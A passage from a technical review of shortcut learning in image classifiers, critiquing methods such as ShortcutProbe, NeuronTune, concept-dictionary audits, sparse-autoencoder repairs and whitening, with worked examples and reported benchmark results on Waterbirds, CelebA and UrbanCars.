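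The second error is that the proof replaces the average of ‖a‖/‖b‖ with the average of ‖a‖ divided by the average of ‖b‖. If ‖a‖ is always 1 and ‖b‖ is 1 or 3 equally often, the average ratio is 0.67, but the ratio of averages is 0.5. The first error can make the result too large and the second can make it too small, so the formula isn't a reliable upper or lower bound on γ.

The argument would fail even if the algebra were corrected. Neither φ nor O depends on the weights w, and ShortcutProbe retrains only the head, so for a given set of training images retraining can't change γ. ‖Oφ(x)‖ measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, not prediction error, since it doesn't use labels. Even if retraining could raise γ, that would only loosen an upper bound on the correlation, which doesn't make the correlation smaller. Zheng and colleagues respond to this last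 point that the bound describes a shortcut before the model learns it, and that retraining reverses the learning, but the lemma doesn't prove this intuition about the method.

The measured accuracies don't depend on the proof, but without it, the only evidence that ShortcutProbe works by unlearning a shortcut comes from the ablations, where random directions also helped.

### Switching off neurons

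Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, remove information from the embedding instead of penalising the head for using it. They call each number in the embedding a neuron. For each neuron and each class, they compute

δ = (median activation on the misclassified images of that class) − (median activation on the correctly classified images of that class)

If δ is positive for any class, they set the neuron to zero for all classes and retrain the head on the remaining neurons. They alternate between finding such neurons and retraining, then choose among the resulting versions using the sum of |δ| over neurons and classes. This choice requires no group labels.

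In the two-number example, the correctly classified landbird is (−1, −1) and the misclassified one is (−1, +1). Shape has a δ of 0 and background has a δ of 2, so the method removes the background. This works because each axis corresponds to one feature. If one neuron instead measured (shape + background)/√2 and the other (background − shape)/√2, the embedding would contain the same information, but both neurons would have a δ of 1.41, and the method would remove shape along with background. ShortcutProbe could still find the background direction, because a subspace doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

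Real neurons are less mixed than this, or the method wouldn't work, but Zheng and colleagues say that a neuron typically represents a mixture of core and spurious attributes. On Waterbirds, even the neurons they keep for the landbird class respond to land backgrounds as well as to birds.

Using half of the validation data to find the neurons to suppress and the other half to retrain the head raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 87.3% on CelebA. DFR with group labels reached 92.4% and 87.0%, so suppressing unnamed neurons did as well as using group labels on these two datasets.

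NeuronTune's ablations isolate the effect of removal better than ShortcutProbe's. On CelebA, the same procedure without suppression reached 73.0%, so zeroing the neurons added 14.3 points. Multiplying them by 0.2 instead gave 71.5%, no better than leaving them unchanged. A linear head can undo this scaling by making its weights on those neurons five times as large, so only zeroing them prevents the head from using them. Pal and colleagues found the same weakness in Chroma-VAE, an earlier method that separates shortcut features from the rest. They report that its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced its nearest-neighbour classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network, because the shortcut was still present at a smaller scale.

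The ablations don't include zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. Since random directions helped in ShortcutProbe, this would be a useful control.

NeuronTune also includes a theorem about a linear model with a core part and a spurious part. Training on biased data gives the spurious part a weight z and the core part a weight 1 − z, with z close to 1. According to the theorem, NeuronTune leaves the spurious weight unchanged and raises the core weight to about z. Both weights would then be close to 1, so on the images that matter, where the two parts disagree, they would nearly cancel and the model would be close to guessing. NeuronTune did much better than this in the experiments. The proof also assumes that each neuron carries the core and spurious parts in roughly equal amounts. Adding up the original model's neurons under this assumption gives z ≈ 1 − z, or z ≈ 0.5, which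 contradicts the assumption that z is close to 1.

Both papers also test on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because standard classifiers get them wrong. ShortcutProbe reached 45.3% and NeuronTune 37.3%, against 24.9% for ordinary training. It isn't clear how much of ShortcutProbe's gain comes from removing shortcuts, because its network started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. Zheng and colleagues say they trained NeuronTune's network from scratch on ImageNet-9, yet both papers report the same figures for ordinary training, so at least one may compare networks with different starting points.

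### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds and CelebA each label a single spurious attribute, so high worst-group accuracy on them doesn't show what happens to other shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars to study two at once. The classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has an urban or country background and, beside the car, an urban or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. Each cue matches the class in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both fail to match it in only 0.25%.

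They found that existing methods often reduced reliance on one cue but increased reliance on the other. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the head receives the two cues and a measurement of the car's shape that is right 90% of the time. The best head weights each input by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives 2.2 for shape and 2.9 for each cue. Suppose we then remove the background and fit the head again.

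| Test images | Accuracy with all three inputs | Accuracy without the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the class | 100% | 100% |
| Only the background misleads | 90% | 100% |
| Only the object misleads | 90% | 0% |
| Both cues mislead | 0% | 0% |

The weight on the object is 2.9 in both heads. In the first head, when only the object was misleading, the background cancelled it out and the shape decided the answer. Without the background, the object always outweighs the shape. Li and colleagues measure reliance on a cue by how much accuracy drops when only that cue misleads. By this measure, reliance on the object would rise steeply even though its weight hasn't changed. A real network may also increase the object's weight.

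ImageNet has a similar problem. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Overlaying such a watermark on all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. After training on images with altered textures, which discourages reliance on texture, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 52 points and lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points instead of 26.7. It is therefore unclear whether this training increased reliance on the watermark, since the larger rise on cartons suggests that it did and the smaller overall drop suggests the opposite.

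Later work suggests that a network may rely less on a strong shortcut when a weaker one is also present. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on ImageNet-9 with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. The background alone reduced performance most, the watermark alone reduced it least, and performance with both was in between. If the effect also works in reverse, removing the watermark would make the background problem worse, but this experiment only added shortcuts.

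The trade-off isn't inevitable. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) trains a pair of models without group labels and reports a worst-group accuracy of 71.6% on UrbanCars, compared with 28.4% for ordinary training and 75.2% for group DRO, which needs the labels. Li and colleagues object that worst-group accuracy mainly reflects the images on which both cues mislead, so you can't tell from a low value which cue is responsible. But worst-group accuracy is the minimum over all eight groups, so the classifier must have been at least 71.6% accurate when only the background misled and when only the object did.

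Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires the user to know which kinds of shortcut are present, but not which images contain them. They report that methods for unknown shortcuts performed worse in their tests.

Neither ShortcutProbe nor NeuronTune reports results on UrbanCars, so whether they strengthen a second shortcut is untested. ShortcutProbe seems more likely to do so because it learns its subspace once, from the original network's predictions, and doesn't search again after retraining the head. NeuronTune does search again, so it could catch a cue that becomes important after the first removal, if the new head makes mistakes that reveal it.

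A more direct test would change only one cue in an image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) sets up such comparisons on UrbanCars by replacing only the background, removing only the object, or doing both. Running these comparisons before and after a repair would show whether the predictions had become more dependent on the cue the repair left in place.

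## Searching among directions that people can recognise

ShortcutProbe and NeuronTune find something to remove but don't show what it represents. Other methods start with a concept dictionary, a set of latent directions chosen so that people can recognise what activates each one, and then decide which entries are shortcuts. An auditor who finds "open water" among the concepts behind the answer "waterbird" knows at once what is wrong. But these methods can't find a shortcut that has no entry in the dictionary, however much the classifier relies on it.

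### A dictionary made from image patches

Vitry and colleagues build a separate dictionary for each class. They start with held-out images that have class labels but no group labels, which they call the audit set. They select the images in this set that the network assigns to the class and cut them into patches, about 50 pixels across on Waterbirds. They enlarge each patch, pass it through the network and record the activations just before the head. A patch may show only waves or only a wing, so the patches already separate some things that appear together in a whole photograph.

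The recorded activations form a matrix A with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

The columns of W are the concepts, ten per class on Waterbirds and CelebA. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one patch. The fit minimises the squared difference between A and UWᵀ. Because concepts can add up but cannot cancel each other out, each tends to match a single kind of visible content. The patches with the largest amounts of a concept show what it responds to. On Waterbirds, a common concept for landbirds responded to dense vegetation, and one for waterbirds responded to open water.

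To describe a new image, they keep W fixed and find the non-negative amounts of the concepts that best reproduce the image's activations. A concept counts as active if its amount is above zero.

### Scoring concepts on misclassified images

The next step is to decide which concepts are shortcuts. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network labels as a landbird, and a false positive is a landbird that it labels as a waterbird. Vitry and colleagues reason that the network probably missed the waterbird in a false negative because the image lacks the shortcut, such as water, and that the shortcut probably misled the network in a false positive.

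They test each concept with a gradient step. This leaves the network's weights fixed and changes the activations a to lower the loss:

a′ = a − d∇L

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, computed with the true label, and d is the step size. The step shows which changes in the activations would move the network towards the right answer. After removing negative values from a′, they work out again which concepts are active. Two scores count the changes:

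E_FN = (false negatives with the concept active after the step − those with it active before) / all false negatives

E_FP = (false positives with the concept active before the step − those with it active after) / all false positives

The bias score S is the average of the two. A concept counts as a shortcut if S is above 0.55. The counts below are invented and cover 40 false negatives and 50 false positives.

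| Concept | Active in false negatives, before → after | Active in false positives, before → after | E_FN | E_FP | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 4 → 40 | 45 → 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bird's outline | 30 → 40 | 10 → 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Open water scores well above the threshold. The outline scores low because most of the misclassified waterbirds already had it and most of the misclassified landbirds did not.

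With only two classes, the gradient contributes less to this score than one might expect, which the paper doesn't discuss. Everything after the chosen activations is linear, so for a misclassified image the step before removing negative values is

a′ − a = d · p · (w_true − w_wrong)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the wrong class, and the two w's are the head's weights for the true class and the wrong class. All false negatives therefore move in the same direction, and all false positives move in the opposite direction. The length of the step also varies by at most a factor of two, because p is between 0.5 and 1 when the network makes a mistake.

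Vitry and colleagues set d to 20,000. Unless their code scales the loss down, a step this long swamps the original activations, and almost the same concepts end up active in every false negative. In their tests the score became more reliable as d grew and then levelled off, which fits this explanation. For a concept that the step switches on in all false negatives and off in all false positives, the score becomes

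S = ½(1 + f_FP − f_FN)

where f_FP and f_FN are the fractions of false positives and false negatives in which the concept was active before the step. Both rows of the table follow this formula. The gradient then only picks out concepts that the head counts in favour of the class, and the mistakes themselves separate water from outline. A score above 0.55 means that the concept was active in false positives more often than in false negatives, by at least ten percentage points.

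A legitimate feature, such as the brass tubing that cornets share with french horns, could easily show a gap of that size. The feature may be inactive when a player's hands hide the tubing of a misclassified cornet, and the score would then flag the feature as a shortcut for "cornet".

### How well the scores match known shortcuts

A direct check on Waterbirds, using masks that separate each bird from its background, showed that background made up more than 80% of the most activating patches on average for concepts that scored above 0.55.

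Vitry and colleagues also measured how well each concept's activity matches the known attribute, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, ignoring its sign, ranges from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). On Waterbirds, the method flagged 4.3 concepts per run, and their correlation with the background averaged 0.389, compared with 0.154 for the other concepts. On CelebA, it flagged 3.2 per run, and their correlation with gender averaged 0.163, compared with 0.124 for the others. These averages include only statistically significant correlations, but more than three-quarters of the unflagged concepts were also significantly correlated. The flagged CelebA concepts are therefore barely more related to gender than the rest, and it is hard to say what they represent.

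The more important test is whether removing the flagged concepts helps. Vitry and colleagues merge the dictionaries of all classes and combine near-duplicates. For each test image, they subtract the flagged concepts from the activations, rescale the result to the activations' original length and pass it to the unchanged head. As a control, they remove the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over ten runs. In Colored MNIST, the classes are handwritten digits, and each digit has its own colour in 95% of its training images.

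| Dataset | Nothing removed | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 ± 1.5 | 63.8 ± 4.0 | 43.7 ± 8.5 |
| CelebA | 43.4 ± 2.5 | 53.8 ± 4.1 | 45.4 ± 17.9 |
| Colored MNIST, audit colours as in training | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 23.0 ± 12.5 | 11.1 ± 9.5 |
| Colored MNIST, audit colours unrelated to digits | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 15.0 ± 12.8 | 4.6 ± 7.0 |
| Colored MNIST, audit colours reassigned | 31.2 ± 5.1 | 30.4 ± 7.1 | 19.1 ± 10.4 |

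The clearest result is on Waterbirds, where removing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, while removing random concepts did not help. Overall accuracy also rose, from 82.1% to 86.4%. The result is still far below the 92.9% from last-layer retraining with group labels, although that figure comes from a larger network.

Performance on CelebA improved by 10.4 points, but the random control varied so much between runs that we can conclude little from it. The difference between flagged and random concepts is 8.4 points, less than half its standard error. Vitry and colleagues say that the control is consistent with an effect specific to the flagged concepts, but it is also consistent with no such effect.

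On Colored MNIST, removing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy with all three audit sets, though only slightly with the third. Removing random concepts left it 10 to 12 points lower still each time, so the flagged concepts were not arbitrary. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network's concepts mix colour with the shape of the digit, so removing one damages the other. Deleting a direction can therefore reduce accuracy even when the direction aligns with a real shortcut.

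### Where the threshold comes from

The method scores concepts without attribute labels, but its settings depend on them. Vitry and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.55 because Waterbirds concepts that scored higher consistently showed background. They also chose the patch size and the number of concepts partly by checking how well a concept matched the known background. They reused these settings for CelebA without tuning, so CelebA is a fairer test of whether the method would work on an unknown shortcut.

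On Colored MNIST, concepts matched colour consistently only at scores of about 0.7 or higher, which suggests a stricter threshold. Vitry and colleagues also trained networks on digits whose colours had no connection with the class, so there was no colour shortcut to find. No concept in these networks scored above 0.7, which they take as a sign that false alarms are unlikely. But at the threshold they used, the method flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts, depending on the audit set. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a score of 0.6 whether a classifier has a shortcut.

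The choice of audit set may also matter. Vitry and colleagues say their Waterbirds audit set has the same bias as the training data, but they took it from the validation images. In the standard version of the dataset, those images have balanced backgrounds, which would give the method far more informative mistakes than a skewed set.

A patch dictionary leaves out anything that a patch can't show. Vitry and colleagues think this is why no single concept captures gender on CelebA, since the evidence for it is spread over the face. The dictionary also leaves out any part of the activations that its ten concepts per class don't reproduce. The factorisation minimises squared error, so a faint trace across a whole image may contribute too little to the error to get its own concept, even if the head gives it a large weight. The part left out receives no score, and it stays in the activations when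 concepts are removed.

Colored MNIST gives an example of a concept missing from the dictionary. The digit nine was usually grey, but the method never flagged a concept for grey in ten runs with each audit set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network treats grey as a default and doesn't encode it strongly. If so, a classifier can benefit from a cue that appears in the dictionary only as the absence of all the other cues.

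### Letting a person judge the entries

Earlier methods avoided the threshold by having a person look at each entry. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way. Its method doesn't need misclassified images.

They multiply each number in an image's embedding by the head's weight for class k, so that the products add up to the class score apart from a constant. They then apply principal component analysis to these products over the training images of that class. This finds perpendicular directions along which the images of the class differ most. Each direction makes a separate contribution α to the score:

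score for class k = Σ α + constant

For hummingbirds, one component responded to bird feeders, which are fully visible in 15% of the training images. A person can inspect only a few of the 2,048 components, so Neuhaus and colleagues kept the 128 with the largest variance. For each one, they started from a grey image and changed it to make α as large as possible. Of the 128, they then kept the ten whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. The method requires a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because images generated with an ordinary network look like noise.

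A researcher then looked at each generated image, five training images and maps of the regions responsible. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues also collected web photographs that show only the spurious feature, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. Four ImageNet classifiers classified such images as "hummingbird". This is better evidence than a correlation that the classifiers rely on the feeder, because there is no bird in the images.

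The analysis subtracts the class average, so the method works best for cues that appear in only some of the class's images. A cue present in every image becomes part of that average and doesn't form a component. The same subtraction limits SpuFix, the remedy proposed by Neuhaus and colleagues, which removes the positive part of α for each spurious component. Suppose a cue has a component to itself and always adds the same amount to the score when present. SpuFix removes 85% of its contribution if it appears in 15% of the class, like the feeder, but only 5% if it appears in 95%, like water behind waterbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues report that SpuFix consistently reduced dependence on the features they had found, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

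*Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller, Roschmann and colleagues, 2023) builds its dictionary from the dataset instead of the classifier. A variational autoencoder compresses each image to 10 or 32 numbers, much as SITAR does, and training encourages each number to capture a separate property. The method ranks the numbers by how strongly they differ between classes, using both the distance between the classes' distributions and the weights of a linear classifier. A person then watches how the reconstructed image changes as one number varies.

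In all six of their datasets, the shortcut was among the top three numbers on both rankings, so they conclude that a person needs to review only three. However, the shortcut was already known for most of these datasets, so it was clear what to look for. The exception was a set of lemon photographs, in which the method revealed that close-ups tended to show bad lemons and distant shots good ones. They believe nobody had noticed this before. Heatmaps of a classifier's activations on the same photographs had also highlighted the background for good lemons.

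This dictionary describes what varies in the data, so it can't show whether a given classifier uses any of that variation. It also leaves out whatever 32 numbers can't preserve. The reconstructions are 128 pixels wide and presumably lose fine texture and compression traces, which a classifier working on the original image could still use. The numbers also don't always correspond to single properties. On chest X-rays, the number that captured the patient's position also changed the appearance of the lungs.

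### Letting a language model judge the entries

A larger dictionary could hold more shortcuts, but a person can't inspect thousands of entries for every classifier. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspect them instead. The classifier had to recognise a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays from CheXpert. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did, so detecting the drain would match the labels as well as detecting the collapsed lung.

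The dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries, here 64 of 12,288. Fel and colleagues kept the 120 entries that best separated patients with and without a pneumothorax. For each entry, the language model received X-rays marked to show where the entry was active, and produced a description and a score from 0 to 10. In one version the score rated whether the entry showed a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other it rated whether the entry showed any cue that isn't evidence of the disease. Entries scoring 8 or more were selected, 24 in the first version and 38 in the second, which included electrodes, text burned into the image and black padding at its edge as well as tubes.

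They used the selected entries to rank 600 other X-rays. Within each diagnosis they paired images from the top 40% with images from the bottom 40%. The average difference within these pairs gave one direction, and the main ways in which the differences varied gave further ones. They then trained a new linear head with a penalty on these directions. In its simplest form, with head weights w and one direction v, training minimises

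ordinary loss + λ(w·v)²

so the head pays for any weight it puts along v.

Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on data balanced between the groups reached 56.0%. Several forms of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result when they used the directions from the language model's choices. Subspaces of eight directions worked better than single directions. Fel and colleagues suggest this is because drains vary in position and course, or because the subspace covers several cues at once.

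The comparison is imprecise because each test group contains only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The target is also low, since the balanced classifier's accuracy on its worst group is 56.0%, only slightly better than guessing.

The language model saw no drain labels, but other steps in the pipeline used them. Within each diagnosis, the 600 X-rays came from equal numbers of patients with and without a drain. The pairs can isolate the drain only if some patients with a pneumothorax don't have one. Fel and colleagues also chose the number of directions and the penalty strength by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires knowing who has a drain. The pipeline therefore automates recognising a shortcut more fully than repairing it.

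Its dictionary is large, but the language model scored only 120 entries, or 1% of it. If a cue is spread over many entries that each separate the classes weakly, those entries would not reach the model. Entries that do reach it are hard to score either way if they have no recognisable content. The version that looks for tubes also requires someone to suspect tubes beforehand, and choosing lipstick as a stand-in for gender on CelebA required a similar prior suspicion.

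When someone can label the shortcut, deleting dictionary entries can work well without a judge. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used 25 labelled images from each group to find the entries most correlated with the shortcut, then set 1% of the entries to zero and left the head unchanged. With a ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 67.9% to 83.3%, compared with 78.4% for retraining the last layer on the same labels. With AlexNet, an older network, retraining did better, at 58.4% against 41.2%.

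### Comparing weights with co-occurrence

Another way to avoid judging each entry by eye is to compare how much it influences a class with how often it appears alongside that class. Chen, Li and Peng (2026) do this for vision transformers in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that imitates part of the network's computation across layers. Each concept in the dictionary has one set of weights for its input and another for its output to later layers. Multiplying the output weights of concept s by the input weights of concept t gives the weight of the connection from s to t. They call the resulting network of concepts a concept circuit.

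For each class, Chen and colleagues find the concept with the most influence on the class score, then look for concepts earlier in the network that have a large weight towards it but are seldom active with it in images of the class. On a transformer trained on ImageNet, this search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Both match features that Neuhaus and colleagues found with a different kind of network and dictionary, which makes the features less likely to be artefacts of either method. But Chen and colleagues report these results for only two classes, and a match with a known list doesn't show how often the search gives false alarms.

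False alarms are a real risk because the search looks for large weights between concepts that are rarely active together, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such weights can arise by accident. They reduce this risk by multiplying each weight by how often the two concepts are active together in general data. To test the correction, they used the corrected weights to choose the ten most important concepts for a class, then replaced those concepts with their average values. In CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the ten concepts by uncorrected weights, so the correction seems to identify concepts that matter more.

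A more basic problem is that the search misses shortcuts that nearly always accompany the class. Ordinary photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so water would have both a large weight and frequent joint activity. Chen and colleagues call such concepts "causal". Combining images from three datasets makes the search less dependent on any one collection, but doesn't help if the cue is common in all three. A shortcut search most needs to find these cues, because one that appears in 95% of a class can do more damage than a rare one, such as graffiti on a few freight cars.

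Their Waterbirds experiment used a different procedure that starts from known backgrounds. They extracted one circuit from images with water and another from images with land, then removed the concepts that appeared in only one circuit. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, while removing random concepts lowered it to 22%. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell slightly, from 98% to 95%. They give no results for the two groups on water, so the effect on the worst-performing of the four groups is unknown. The transcoder also mainly represents the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, and only indirectly reflects the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image.

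A recognisable concept is weak evidence of a shortcut unless its influence on the prediction has been measured. In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to an object detector and found an entry that responded to hands. It was often active when the detector predicted a knife or a phone, even in images where the object was missing or unclear. They suggest that the detector may sometimes treat a hand as evidence for the object. But they didn't test whether changing the entry changed the prediction, so the detector might represent the hand without using it to recognise the object.

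## Information that is encoded and information that is used

A network encodes information if someone can recover it from the network's internal numbers, and relies on that information if its predictions depend on it. For example, an object detector can represent a hand without using it to recognise a knife, a possibility that Nandigramwar and colleagues did not rule out. A cue is a shortcut only if the network relies on it, but encoding is much easier to show than reliance.

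### A test for each

The usual test for encoding is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on embeddings instead of images. To test whether embeddings encode the background, researchers label the background of some images, fit a probe to predict that label from the embedding, and measure its accuracy on other images. High accuracy shows that the embedding encodes the background, but low accuracy is less conclusive because the embedding may contain the information in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

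The test for reliance is to change the background and leave the bird alone. If s is the score for "waterbird", the effect of the background is

Δ = s(bird on water) − s(same bird on land)

The classifier relies on the background if Δ, the change in its output when the background changes, isn't zero. Researchers can change the background in the image, by pasting the bird onto another scene, or in the embedding, by moving the embedding along a direction that encodes the background.

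In the two-number example, a head that uses only shape ignores the background, even though the second number gives the background of every image and a probe can therefore predict it with 100% accuracy. Moving a landbird from land to water changes its embedding from (−1, −1) to (−1, +1), but its score stays at −1.

The score can also change without changing the predicted label. The repaired head from earlier computes twice shape plus half background, so the same move raises its score from −2.5 to −1.5. This head and the one that uses only shape both classify all four kinds of image correctly, so they have the same worst-group accuracy, even though the repaired head still relies slightly on the background.

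*Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that high probe accuracy did not mean that a language model used the information for its main task. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a mismatch in both directions in vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks keep a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image. Huang and Chang copied these numbers from one image to another and checked whether the predicted count changed. In the middle layers, copying the numbers for the objects strongly affected the predicted count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but copying the numbers had no effect.

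A probe can also detect something other than its intended concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur alongside it. For example, a background probe trained only on waterbirds over water and landbirds over land could learn to detect the type of bird instead. Its training images need to include bird types and backgrounds that vary independently.

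### Detecting a cue and changing it

The best direction for detecting a cue can differ from the direction in which the cue moves the embedding. Suppose the first number in the embedding is shape plus background and the second is background alone. Moving a bird from land to water changes both numbers by the same amount, so the embedding moves along (1, 1). The best probe for the background uses only the second number, so its direction is (0, 1).

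A head with weights w is unaffected by the background only if w·(1, 1) = 0. The head (1, −1) meets this condition, since subtracting the second number from the first leaves shape. The head (1, 0) has no weight on the probe's direction, yet it computes shape plus background. Penalising a head's weight on the probe's direction can therefore leave its reliance on the background intact.

Fel and colleagues measured how much the choice of direction matters on Waterbirds. When they penalised the head along the difference between the average embeddings of water and land images, which estimates the direction of movement, worst-group accuracy reached about 90%. It reached about 80% with the direction of a logistic probe fitted on the same images, and only a little over 60% with that of a least-squares probe. Sparse autoencoders have one set of weights for detecting each dictionary entry and another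 for writing it back into the activations, and Fel and colleagues similarly recommend using the second set to change a concept.

### When the shortcut never fails in training

Under perfect confounding, the cue matches the class in every training image, so the only training images in the two-number example are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A head (a, b) gives them scores of a + b and −(a + b). Heads with the same a + b therefore have the same loss, whether they use shape, background or both, and more training images of the same kind would not distinguish them.

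As with the pneumonia scans from two hospitals, detectors that learn from mistakes have little useful evidence. The network may still misclassify a dim photograph where both the bird and the lake are hard to see. But that photograph doesn't separate the bird from the lake, so whatever it shares with correctly classified images could come from either.

Images that break the pattern can be hard to find once training is complete, even if there are only a few. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, notes that the training loss no longer distinguishes them because the network has fitted each one individually. But a fixed disturbance to the input flips the network's predictions on these images far more often than on others. Rebalancing the training data with the images found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true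 group labels. The standard training set has 240 such images, and this method would also fail if there were none.

Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background. They tested on 256 other birds, half from each class, and showed each bird on both backgrounds. They used DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images, with an embedding of 384 numbers. They either froze it and trained only a head, or trained the whole network.

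The missing information came from 64 more birds, each shown on land and on water. The average difference between the two versions' embeddings gave the background direction without class labels. When the whole network was being trained, this direction was recomputed every 100 steps.

They then compared seven penalties on reliance, each the square of a measure of how the class score responds to this direction. "Gradient" uses the slope of the score along the direction, and "Gradient × Input" multiplies that slope by the amount of background in the embedding. "Deletion" uses the change in score when that amount is removed, "Shuffle" replaces it with the amount from another image, and "Noise" adds a random amount. "SmoothGrad" and "Integrated Gradients" average the slope over several points. For a linear head on a frozen network, all seven are the (w·v)² penalty from the chest X-rays at different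 strengths, with v now the background direction.

Ordinary training of the whole network reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. The table shows the results with the penalties, averaged over three runs. Its last column shows how well the original background direction still ranked water images above land images, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| What was trained | Worst-group accuracy | Background readable afterwards |
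|---|---|---|
| Linear head, network frozen | above 95% | as before |
| Three-layer head, network frozen | above 94% | as before |
| Whole network, penalty on the embedding | 93% to 97.7% | near 1 for Gradient, SmoothGrad and Noise; towards 0.5 for the most accurate penalties |
| Whole network, penalty at the ninth block | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1 |

With the network frozen, the embedding can't change, so the background stays as readable as it was and the head just stops using it. Training the whole network allows a second solution, because Gradient × Input is small if the head doesn't use the background, but also if the embedding contains little information about it. Fel and colleagues found that under this penalty, the average embeddings of land and water images within each class became nearly identical, while under the Gradient penalty they stayed apart. Both penalties reduced reliance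 on the background, but only Gradient × Input removed the information. A probe run after a repair therefore can't show whether the repair worked.

They also tried methods that erase the background from the embedding instead of penalising its use. On the frozen network, these methods reached similar accuracy but left the original direction near chance at separating land from water. One of them, LEACE, makes the average activations of land and water images equal. After it was applied at the ninth block, a newly fitted linear probe scored only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. For example, suppose a number is +1 or −1 equally often for water images and always 0 for land images. Its average is 0 for both, and ranking images by it is no better than chance, but its square separates them perfectly.

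The accuracy figures are somewhat coarse because each test group has 128 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.8 points. A larger limitation is that someone had to know the background was the problem in order to photograph the same bird on both backgrounds or, as here, paste it onto them. The experiment shows that a known direction is enough to remove a perfectly confounded shortcut, but not how to find that direction when nobody knows what to vary.

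### Changing reliance without changing the information

One way to reduce reliance on a shortcut without knowing its direction is to assume that shortcuts vary more than other features. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary linear classifiers rely more on directions along which the embeddings vary a lot. Suppose shape takes the values ±1 and background ±5. A weight of 0.2 on background moves the score as far as a weight of 1 on shape. Training usually penalises squared weights, either explicitly or through the behaviour of gradient descent, so the penalty is 0.04 for using background and 1 for using shape.

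Whitening removes this advantage. It subtracts the average embedding, rotates the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and rescales each coordinate to the same variance. These steps are reversible, so they remove no information that a linear classifier could use and only change which solution is easiest to learn.

Whitening a ResNet-50's embeddings before fitting the head raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also helped on CelebA. Rescaling each embedding dimension without removing the correlations between dimensions did worse than whitening, by 23.6 points on Waterbirds. Whitening also helped on Waterbirds when added to last-layer retraining with group labels, but it made no significant difference on CelebA in that setting.

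Classifiers with the same information in their embeddings can thus rely on it to very different degrees. The result is also relevant to ShortcutProbe, whose similarity loss favours directions with large values. This may help it find backgrounds but would make a faint cue harder to find.

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that features with high variance aren't always spurious. Their theory also suggests that whitening weakens as the shortcut becomes more reliable. They analyse artificial data with a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features, and derive the weights that a whitened classifier approaches. If ρ is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, and σ² is the variance of the noise in each of the two features, the core feature counts for

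(1 + σ² − ρ²) / (ρσ²)

times as much as the spurious one, once both are on the same scale. With their value of σ² = 0.01, this ratio is 46 if the attribute matches the label in 90% of images, 22 at 95% and 5 at 99%. As the match approaches 100% the ratio approaches 1. The two features then cancel whenever they disagree, and the classifier is reduced to guessing. Whitening is therefore a poor answer to perfect confounding.

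### Shortcut learning across the layers

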